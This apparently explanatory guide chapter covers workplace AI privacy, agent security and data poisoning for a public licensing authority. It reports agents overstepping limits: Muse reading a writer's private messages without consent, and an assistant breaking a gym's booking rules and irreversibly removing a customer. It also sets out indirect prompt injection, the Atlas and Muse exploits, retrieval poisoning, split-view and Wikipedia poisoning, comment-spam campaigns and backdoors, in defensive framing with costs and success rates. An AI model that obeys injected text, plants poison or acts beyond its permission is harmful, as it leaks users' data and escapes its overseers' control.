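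Redaction removes sensitive details from a prompt and keeps the rest. *Redakto* (2026) describes a tool that finds personal information in a text and replaces it, for example with the label "name", before the user gives the text to a chatbot. This would suit an inspector who wants help structuring a letter and does not need to reveal who will receive it.

Automatic redaction has the same difficulty with meaning as pattern matching. *RedacBench* (2026), which introduces a test for redaction by language models, notes that existing methods often either leave in information that is sensitive because of its meaning or remove so much that the text loses its value. For example, a tool might delete the name of the station but leave in the mentions of the widow, the bakery and the hospital.

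Even successful redaction can make a model's answers worse. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested this by having a small language model answer prompts in their original and redacted forms, and a second model choose the better answer. The second model preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 cases involving personal information and 80% of 50 involving secrets. A judge from a different family of models gave a similar result on 20 cases. The paper describes the loss of quality as modest. It seems worse than that, given how often the original prompt produced the preferred answer, although the test did not measure how much better those answers were, and a larger model might cope better with missing names.

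### Warnings and training

A warning screen appears either when somebody opens an AI tool or when they try to send something sensitive. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested the second kind with ten computer science students. The students worked on emails, contracts and customer complaints with a simulated ChatGPT. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send names, addresses, dates of birth or certain other details. It offered to remove each item, replace it with a fake one or make it less specific.

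Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details in their material. With it, nine tried to send sensitive details while doing the main tasks. Three of them anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The tenth student hardly used the chatbot.

The researchers designed the panel to ignore other sensitive information, such as health and financial details. Only one student looked for and removed those details. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected that the panel had missed something, but did nothing about it. One student stopped anonymising after opting out of model training, apparently believing that the opt-out was enough protection. A warning can therefore make people more careful about the information it flags but falsely confident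 about the rest.

Ten students are far too few to estimate how many leaks a warning would prevent in an office. Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain some of the change. But unlike the workplace surveys, the study recorded what people did.

Much larger experiments have tested security training, though for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month study of more than 19,500 employees at a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation sent them fake phishing emails, and those who clicked on a link saw either a training page or, in the control group, an error message.

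Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. One reason is that few people paid attention to the training page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a far better result. At an organisation with more than 1,300 employees, regular fake emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility to phishing by 52% within six to eight months. The paper notes that other influences may have affected its results. The difficulty of the emails can make a large difference. In Ho and colleagues' trial, some fake emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%, so failure rates can fall simply because later emails are easier to spot. Their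 trial is the stronger evidence because it had an untrained control group.

Phishing research is only a rough guide to what people put in AI prompts. A phishing victim has been deceived, whereas the inspector knows what the complaint file contains and chooses to upload it. A clear rule might help more in that situation. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues, in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing again. If most of the benefit comes from a timely reminder, a brief warning at the moment of upload may be more effective than an hour-long course in January.

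### The log becomes a sensitive archive

In the Irish example, the log records who used the assistant and when, the full prompt and answer, and a reference to any uploaded file. The security team needs this detail to detect breaches and find out what somebody disclosed.

The team can't read the whole log, which grows by about 50,000 prompts a month if each of 500 employees sends five prompts per working day. It has to search for suspicious terms or read a sample. A search for names and card numbers would miss the widow with the bakery, just as the filter did. Because the review is monthly, a file may also have been with the vendor for weeks before anyone notices.

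Information can also leak from detailed logs. When the inspector breaks the rules and uploads the complaint file, the log stores another copy of whatever the inspector pasted and of the summary. Over a year, the log would collect draft decisions, staff grievances and fragments of legal advice from every team, which would make it more convenient for an intruder than the original files.

The authority can limit this risk by letting only a few people read the text of prompts, recording each time they do, and deleting the text after a fixed period. It has to choose that period carefully, because a team that deletes prompts after two weeks cannot investigate an upload it discovers in the third week.

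Eindhoven's case shows why the records matter. According to Lintermans, the Dutch city examined a 30-day sample of uploads to public AI websites and found youth care records, internal reports and CVs. The sample let the city identify the kinds of files its staff had sent in that period, but it reveals little about the months before.

### The first hours after a leak

The inspector who uploaded the complaint file should tell the security team before deleting anything. The authority needs an exact copy of the file and the conversation to identify the people the leak affects. People will report themselves only if they expect fair treatment, which is why the NCSC recommends a no-blame approach to unapproved technology. It warns that punishing one person makes colleagues reluctant to speak up.

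Once the team has its copy, the inspector can delete the chat, any separately saved version of the file and any link that shares the conversation. If the chatbot keeps a memory of facts about the user, the inspector should clear that too. Unlike a complainant's medical history, passwords and access keys can be replaced, which makes the leaked ones useless. The authority should replace them immediately, without waiting for the provider.

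The authority should then write to the provider and ask whether the deletion covers backups and subcontractors, whether a reviewer read the conversation or a safety filter flagged it, whether the text has entered a training dataset, and whether a court order prevents deletion. With a public tool, the request may have to come from the inspector, who holds the account, and the authority has no contract that entitles it to an answer. Eindhoven asked OpenAI to delete its files, blocked public AI websites and limited staff to Copilot in the city's own secured environment.

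Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" (quoted in LexBlog, 2025). If the risk is high, the organisation must also inform the people affected. It must keep an internal record even of breaches it does not report.

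The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned Dutch employers that entering personal data into a chatbot can count as a breach, because the company behind it may gain unauthorised access to the data. An authority subject to the GDPR would probably have to report the upload of the complaint file, because the file links a named person to an illness and went to a company with no contract to protect it. If the inspector had uploaded the file to an enterprise tool instead, the upload might have broken the authority's policy without being a reportable breach.

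Seventy-two hours is too short to answer every question, so organisations can send an incomplete notice and add to it later. After criminals broke into its systems in March 2026, the Dutch municipality of Epe sent a provisional notice on 13 March, within the time limit, and a supplement on 18 March (Gemeente Epe, *Evaluatie datalek*, 2026). A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects first reports to remain "very high-level" even if the EU allows more time.

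The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) states that the change was not yet law on 20 August 2026. Under the proposal, the authority might not have to report a breach involving a single complaint file if it judged misuse unlikely.

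The authority's lawyers also need to know quickly, because the file quotes legal advice. In *One prompt can cost you privilege*, the law firm CMS describes a Rotterdam ruling of 12 June 2026 about a suspect who had used ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. The magistrate pointed out that an external AI system stores both what people enter and what it generates. A criminal suspect's draft is quite different from a public body's file, but an opponent in a licensing dispute could use the same argument to try to obtain the advice.

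## What changes when an AI tool can read files, browse and act?

Rules about what staff may paste into an AI tool work only while staff choose what the tool receives. Once an employee connects the tool to a mailbox, file store or browser, the tool selects what to read for each task the employee sets. It may also act on what it finds, for example by answering an email. A tool that carries out several such steps without waiting for a person is usually called an AI agent.

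Suppose the licensing authority's inspector types "Get me ready for tomorrow's meeting about the gas heaters" into a connected agent. Even the strictest rule on pasting would allow that sentence. But to carry out the task, the agent might search the inspector's mail for "heater", open the 40-page complaint file attached to one message and the legal advice attached to another, and send the text of both to the model. The inspector has pasted neither document and may not remember that the legal advice was there.

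The authority's upload filter may miss this too. If the authority keeps its mail with a cloud company and the agent runs on the provider's computers, the file can travel from one company's servers to the other's without passing through the inspector's laptop. The browser-based assistant in Ireland's worked example avoids the problem because it cannot open mailboxes or shared files.

### Dots and Muse

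In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks.

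Dots also look for work that nobody has requested. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. To find such things, an agent has to read a lot of material that turns out to be irrelevant, and in a work mailbox some of it would be confidential.

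On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus, a personal plan, so they are now a public tool that many staff could already have. They are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. An authority that approved ChatGPT Enterprise as a chatbot should check whether it now also has an agent.

Since the same day, dots have been able to sign in to websites with passwords stored in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). The user has to approve the login, and OpenAI says the model never sees the password when 1Password is used. But according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, so one approval can cover many later visits.

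Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. It connects to email, Instagram, Facebook and the user's car or home, and each user's agent runs on its own computer in the cloud. Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta, says in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent can also write its own connections to other services. An employer that blocks a fixed list of connections may therefore miss some. Sheasha also admits that letting the agent run unattended in staff's inboxes "didn't always work out as planned".

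Agents can go wrong even when no one is attacking them. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* describes Muse browsing a writer's texts without consent. In August 2026 an AI assistant (not identified as Muse) changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, used the case to warn that agents may achieve a goal through shortcuts the user never approved.

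### Why a model may obey a document

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and an AI tool that reads the page may follow them. The attacker can do this without access to the victim's account, by sending an email or publishing a page that the tool later reads.

The weakness comes from how a model receives text. When the inspector asks for a summary of new mail, the service combines the provider's standing instructions, the inspector's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, and providers train their models to give the user's request priority over anything in an email. But that priority is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces, so a sentence in an email that reads like a request can still change what the model does next. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune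 (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

OpenAI gives an example of how this can turn a reading task into data leakage. A user gives an agent access to email for a routine job. One message, sent by an attacker, contains misleading text that leads the agent to search the mailbox for bank statements and send them to the attacker. In the authority's case, the inspector would have asked only for a summary, and the attacker could be a heater manufacturer that wants the legal advice about its own licence.

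This theft works only if the agent can read private information, reads something the attacker wrote, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents it. Most useful agents read some outside text, since even an agent with no web access may read email from strangers. It is easier to restrict the agent's access to private information or its ability to send information out.

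An agent can leak information just by opening a web address, because the address can itself contain data and the site's owner receives all of it. OpenAI therefore checks addresses against an index of public pages that it compiles without access to users' conversations. An address containing somebody's private details would not normally be in that index. If an address is not in the index, the agent must try another site or the user must approve the address after a warning. This blocks one route for leaks, but a page at a well-known public address can still contain hidden instructions.

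### Attacks that researchers found first

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed an attack on ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions hidden in an email in the test inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation email instead. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI then trained the agent directly against such attacks. The company still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

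A more serious case involved Muse, which Meta had designed on the assumption that attackers would sometimes control the agent. Meta keeps the agent in a walled-off part of its cloud computer, without the real passwords, and sends all its outside traffic through a gatekeeper called Sentinel. On 20 November 2026 the security company NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could still copy a user's private conversations and stored memories to an outside server, and alter them, without the user seeing a request for approval. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes how the researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's browser with one in the Linux operating system to take over the whole cloud computer, which gave them the stored credentials and control of Sentinel.

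This was a laboratory demonstration and did not reach other users' machines. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every weakness before publication, though Meta has not confirmed this publicly. Because the takeover relied on ordinary software flaws, training the model to ignore hidden instructions might not have prevented it.

Two months earlier, an outside researcher had reported a different flaw through Meta's reward programme. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), the flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's cloud computer.

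### How often do models resist?

A single percentage is a poor measure of an AI agent's security. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warns that results from current tests can change with small differences in wording or scenario and only partly reflect real use. Models may also behave differently during testing. The report concludes that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

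Even a model with a high resistance rate can be vulnerable to repeated attacks. If a model resists 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance that at least one works (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100). Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the attacker keeps sending the same failed email, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

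The companies' conduct suggests that attacks are difficult but possible. Meta offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. In June 2026 OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a way to curb data theft by prompt injection. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* warns that the industry's protections do not yet fully address the risks of connected apps and web access. An employer should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a deceived agent can reach.

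### When somebody tampers with the documents a tool looks up

Many tools look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval. The authority might use it so that a chatbot answers from current fee schedules and internal guides. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the inspector asks "Can we waive the fee for a charity?", the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on those passages.

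Embeddings need protection too, even though they look meaningless to a person. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an eavesdropper intercepts embeddings and reconstructs personal data from them.

Anyone who can add or edit a document in the collection can influence the answers. If the authority indexes its correspondence, an applicant could send a letter falsely stating that charities have been exempt from the fee since March. The chatbot might find that letter alongside the genuine fee schedule and repeat the claim. A filter for hidden instructions would probably miss the letter because it contains no instructions.

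The false letter can take effect faster than poisoned training data, and the authority can undo it more easily. Poisoned data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and the effect is then in the model's parameters, where nobody can simply delete it. The letter can change answers as soon as the software indexes it, but only answers to questions for which the software retrieves it. Once the authority removes the letter and its indexed passages, the model no longer receives them.

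Removing the letter does not correct decisions staff have already made based on it. The claim may also remain elsewhere, such as in a summary saved to the same collection or in an agent's stored memory. The NebuSec researchers could alter Muse's memories, among other things, and a false memory could affect later tasks long after the agent had left the malicious page.

Finding the responsible document is much easier if the tool cites its sources. The Australian agency and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, and that logs record what the agents retrieved. NCSC-IE asks public bodies whether they keep version histories and unalterable access logs for their data, so that they can quickly restore a known good state. A simpler precaution for the authority would be to exclude letters from outsiders from the collection its chatbot uses to answer questions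 about rules.

### What national agencies advise about agents

The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the main international advice on agents. It is non-binding and mostly concerns systems larger than one employee's assistant, but the same measures apply. The table adapts four of them to the licensing authority. The costs in the last column are an interpretation.

| Measure | What the agencies recommend | What it limits | What it costs in usefulness |
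|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it | The amount of data that an attack or mistake can reach | An agent that can open only the calendar cannot find the email explaining why a meeting moved |
| Separate accounts | Give each agent its own identity and keys | Confusion over who acted; also lets IT staff shut off the agent without locking out an employee | More accounts to manage, and no agents that work only through an employee's own login |
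| Human approval | Require a person's consent before actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse | Unwanted messages, deletions and payments | The agent stops and waits, so it saves less time |
| Logging | Record prompts, tool use, retrieved information and actions, and give agents no write access to the logs | The time an incident goes unnoticed | Storage, staff time and another archive of sensitive text |

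Least privilege has the most predictable effect, because it works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. It also stops employees from using an agent to reach files they are not allowed to open. The guidance describes a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that carries out an action for someone who has no right to do it directly. If the authority's agent can open every file, an employee outside the complaints team could ask it about the complainant's illness and get details they could not open in the document store. The agent should therefore have no more access than the person asking.

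Giving agents separate accounts is hard to reconcile with the way public agents work. If an agent logs in to a website with an inspector's saved password, the site will probably record a visit by the inspector. The agencies warn that when attackers act through a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and investigators notice the problem later.

Human approval offers less protection than it appears to. By the time an agent asks permission to send the legal advice to a stranger, it has usually already passed the text to the provider's model, so refusing can prevent only the second disclosure. Approval can also fail completely, as in the Muse demonstration, where no request appeared. And an inspector who approves 30 routine actions a day may stop reading the requests. The agencies want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need consent.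 If they kept the list short, with actions such as external emails, deletions and payments, people would get fewer requests and have more reason to read them carefully.

Agents are difficult to log because they produce so much text. A chatbot's log might contain one question and one answer, while an agent's log for the same task may show it opening 20 messages, searching the web and revising its plan several times. The agencies acknowledge that such logs are often repetitive and poorly structured. Some of an agent's tools may also operate outside the systems the organisation monitors.

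Organisations with business accounts have some ways to apply these measures. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes controls that let administrators grant access by role and restrict write actions, which change something in a connected app. An authority could let an agent read the calendar but not alter it. However, a read-only connection does not prevent leaks if the agent can also browse the web. NCSC-IE asks whether public bodies include connectors, the links between an AI system and other services, in their record of AI assets. Listing them is a sensible first step because an organisation cannot restrict connections it does not know about.

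The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out connecting an agent to the inspector's mailbox, because it holds the complaint file as well as routine messages. An agent that checks the public register for licences about to expire would qualify, and one that books meeting rooms might too, if it cannot see what the meetings are about. The authority could then widen the agent's access in stages, as the agencies suggest, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

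This makes Dots and Muse much less useful, since they are most useful to people who give them access to everything. The agencies accept that loss, and advise organisations to prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes over "efficiency gains" until security practices and testing methods mature. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the organisation could simplify or drop the task.

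## How can outsiders get tampered material into a training dataset?

Outsiders can usually tamper with a training dataset without breaking into the developer's systems, because developers copy much of their training data from websites that other people own or can edit. An outsider can change the material at its source and wait for a developer to collect it. Researchers have shown that this can be cheap, but there is little public evidence that anyone has damaged a generative AI model this way. An organisation that trains on its own records also has to consider the people who can already edit them.

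### What a poisoner may want

Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike the honest mistakes common on the web. Honest mistakes do fairly little damage to large models because they point in many different directions. A poisoner's examples all push the model the same way, so a tiny share of the data can change its answers on one subject.

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything, which *Securing AI Systems* (2025) classes as untargeted poisoning. Developers have a reasonable chance of noticing this because the model's scores fall in ordinary tests. A false claim about one subject is harder to notice. If a manufacturer's web pages teach a model that the company's gas heaters are exempt from inspection, the model still writes good letters and summarises statutes correctly. Only someone who asks about those heaters and already knows the rules will see the error.

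A backdoor is even harder to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction. Suppose the licensing authority fine-tunes a model to recommend which applicants need an inspection. A backdoored version could recommend "no inspection" whenever an application contains an odd phrase known only to the attacker. The authority could test the model on a thousand ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

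People sometimes also use the word "poisoning" when a chatbot repeats false material from a live web search, without having been trained on it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a web page of lies about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the lies. Providers do not normally collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a live search. This resembles the false letter in the authority's document collection, and the provider can correct it by no longer retrieving the page.

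### Web addresses that change hands

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption for the picture found there. The compilers publish a list because storing hundreds of millions of images is expensive and may infringe copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was published.

In split-view poisoning, the content at a web address changes between the day the dataset is compiled and the day a developer downloads it. For example, a dataset might list the address of a shop's photograph with the caption "gas heater with safety valve". The shop closes and stops paying for its web address, and somebody else buys it and puts a different picture there. The list does not change, but every later download contains the new picture.

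Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets a stranger could have taken over by buying expired addresses. For about $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular image datasets. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. New datasets were vulnerable too. Compiling the list for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already at expired addresses, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

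To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the addresses and counted the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures, so they did not corrupt anyone's training data.

The researchers tested the effect on a model in their own laboratory, using a copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten chosen pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with copies of that picture and left the original captions in place. The trained model then mistook the chosen picture for the object in the captions in 60% of cases. In a similar test, a filter for sexual and other unsuitable images wrongly flagged about 90% of the harmless pictures targeted. Both tests used models that match images with captions, so the percentages do not apply to chatbots.

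Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In a dataset for which they had the original images, they searched for web addresses whose owner and images had both changed. The only suspicious one belonged to a reseller of web addresses who was showing advertisements. They also checked a few thousand addresses in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. Neither search found signs of a large campaign, but a careful attacker who changed only a handful of images might have escaped both.

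The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of the images, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed, and the most popular download program can check them. The LAION-400M team made the checks optional because they also reject images that have only been resized, and some developers would rather have the extra data. Three large datasets released after the paper first came out had no hashes.

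### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes a complete copy, or snapshot, twice a month for developers to train on instead of its live pages. Volunteers undo most malicious edits quickly, but if the copying program reaches an article before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Vandals can exploit this by editing an article just before it is copied, which is called frontrunning.

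The timing is predictable because Wikipedia announces when each snapshot begins and copies articles in a regular order. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually estimate when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. About 32% of the reversals in their records took more than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot.

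This figure, which others have quoted without explaining its assumptions, is the success rate of a hypothetical attacker who makes one well-timed edit to every article and meets no resistance. The researchers acknowledged that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried this. For an attacker interested in only a few articles, the figure means that each edit has roughly a one in 15 chance of getting into the snapshot. A heater manufacturer that altered three articles would probably fail that month, though it could try again at the next snapshot. The researchers made no edits and worked entirely from Wikipedia's public records.

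Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were more vulnerable than English, and the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. Models for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia because they have less other text to train on.

Wikipedia could reduce the risk by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. According to the paper, volunteers would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies including the US National Security Agency (NSA), still described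 the snapshots as happening at known times. The guidance treats both kinds of poisoning as "viable threats" because neither needs much skill.

### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia is now a small part of the training data for large language models. It supplied more than three quarters of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. Most of the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of copied web pages. To poison that material, an attacker would need a way to write on many unrelated websites.

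In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders can get tampered material into training datasets through public comment sections. Their main contribution is to follow a comment from the web page to the finished dataset, through steps that earlier work had mostly ignored. Their estimate has three stages: whether the page lets outsiders add text, whether that text remains after software extracts the words from the page, and whether the page then passes the developer's filters.

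The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They then took stored copies of pages that had them, replaced real comments with their own short questions and answers, and ran the pages through the same kind of filters that the makers of Dolma 3 used. The table applies their percentages to a million pages. The last three rows together make up the filtering stage, and about 5.5% of pages pass it.

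| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall chance is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. As Graf and colleagues point out, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to reach that number.

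A smaller campaign might be enough for some purposes. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many documents through. Nearly all of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. Based on the same percentages, an attacker who skipped such pages would need to post about 6,300 comments, which automated spam could easily do.

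The true number could be much higher, because the researchers only simulated posting on real websites, to avoid harming the sites and their readers. They tested actual posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings. They counted any page with a comment section as open, even if strangers could not use it. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, placing 250 documents would take about 820,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments before a crawler (a program that copies web pages) arrived, and the study could not measure how many.

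The filters gave little protection against the tampering. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the altered pages. The filters judge a page as a whole, and a 40-word comment hardly changes a long article. The researchers also had a language model revise failed comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly improve their chances of passing. Commercial developers may use stricter filters or leave out comments entirely, so the 5.5% applies only to the open system tested.

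### Why advertisements fail, and what survives rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements on other people's websites does not get text into Common Crawl. This would otherwise seem an even easier method, since anyone can buy them. Ad networks fill the space on a page only when a visitor's browser runs a small program. Common Crawl saves the page without running it, so the copy contains an empty box. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising spaces in its files.

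They then revisited 10,000 pages with software that runs these programs. Most of the ad spaces now filled, but usually with a frame loaded from another company's site, and the words in such a frame do not become part of the page's own text. About 6% of the spaces contained text, but advertisers had written none of it.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. This removes most of the strangest kinds of poison. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, random characters meant to teach a model to produce nonsense survived in only 1.2% of documents. A backdoor trigger in another test survived in 6.7%. But false claims in ordinary English, such as that one brand is better than another, survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original.

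Rewriting may not remove every backdoor either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of poisoning that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

### Did the poisoned comments change the models?

Graf and colleagues measured the effect of comments that get through by training small language models on web text mixed with sentences that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. An unbiased model would favour the promoted company half the time.

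The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean data. When one token in 1,000 came from the poison, this rose to 71.5%. Even one token in 100,000 raised it to 63.7%.

Most of this bias disappeared after instruction tuning on clean examples, which teaches a model to answer questions. After tuning, the largest model favoured the promoted company 54.0% of the time at the highest dose, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same tuning. About 14% of the original effect remained in the largest model, compared with about 40% in the smallest, which had 65 million parameters. When the poison had no "question" and "answer" labels, so that it looked more like an ordinary comment, the effect on the largest model disappeared.

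These experiments are weak evidence that spam comments could change what a finished chatbot tells its users. The difference that remained in the largest model may be partly chance, since the researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, and the highest dose left slightly less bias than one a tenth its size. It is also unclear how far the result applies to commercial models, which are far larger and are tuned for much longer. However, the researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data found that fine-tuning can hide what a model has learned without erasing it.

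The doses were also large compared with the 250 documents needed for a backdoor. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose was about 520,000 poisoned tokens. At around 50 tokens per comment, an attacker would have needed roughly 10,000 comments in the dataset, and would have had to post more than 250,000 to get that many included. Changing a model's opinion through comment sections therefore looks considerably harder than it does from the figure of 190,000 attempts alone.

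At least one group is openly trying to poison web data. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to feed bad training data to AI companies' crawlers. Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. Nobody has shown that the project changed a model.

### Insiders, contractors, feedback and other people's datasets

The licensing authority is unlikely to train a model on billions of web pages, but it might fine-tune one on 20,000 complaint files. The people who handle those files would then be best placed to tamper with the data. A staff member with permission to edit them could change the recorded outcome of 100 old decisions about one company's heaters, without having to time the edits or get past a filter. Those 100 files would be 0.5% of the collection, 50 times the 0.01% share of an image dataset that an attacker could buy for $60.

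NSA and its partner agencies advise organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives, but give no examples of insiders who tampered with it. The best-known related case is from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The intern sabotaged the training process and, as far as is publicly known, not the data, but the case shows that people inside AI companies sometimes interfere with training.

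Contractors can also tamper with training data. Many organisations pay outside firms to label training examples, for instance to mark photographs of heaters as "safe" or "unsafe", or to choose the better of two draft replies. A dishonest labeller can give wrong answers. The authority could catch some of these by having a second person label a sample, although it might struggle to tell deliberate errors from careless ones. *SAGE* (2026) describes a stealthier method, in which the attacker leaves the label correct but subtly alters the example. A second labeller would agree with the label and miss the alteration. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a labelling contractor deliberately poisoning a generative model.

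Tampering through user feedback is better documented, though in an older kind of AI. In 2018 a Google security researcher, Elie Bursztein, described at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Spammers had reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let them through. Attackers could do the same to a chatbot whose provider trains it on "thumbs up" clicks. If the authority retrained its model on highly rated replies, it would receive so few ratings that a handful of people could have a noticeable effect. The agencies recommend handling feedback as securely as any other training data.

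An organisation may also bring in tampered material by downloading somebody else's dataset or model. It has no control over who edited the material beforehand, and a model built on a compromised model may be compromised too. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can lead coding agents, which write and run software, to execute an attacker's commands. Most public evidence of such attacks comes from research, so it is hard to estimate how often they happen.

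For the authority, these nearer routes matter more than expired web addresses or the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. It can find out who can edit its complaint files and who labels its examples. The agencies give stricter advice about training on text gathered from the web. They say an organisation that lacks the resources to examine such data properly should not use it for now.

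## How much tampered data does it take to change a model?

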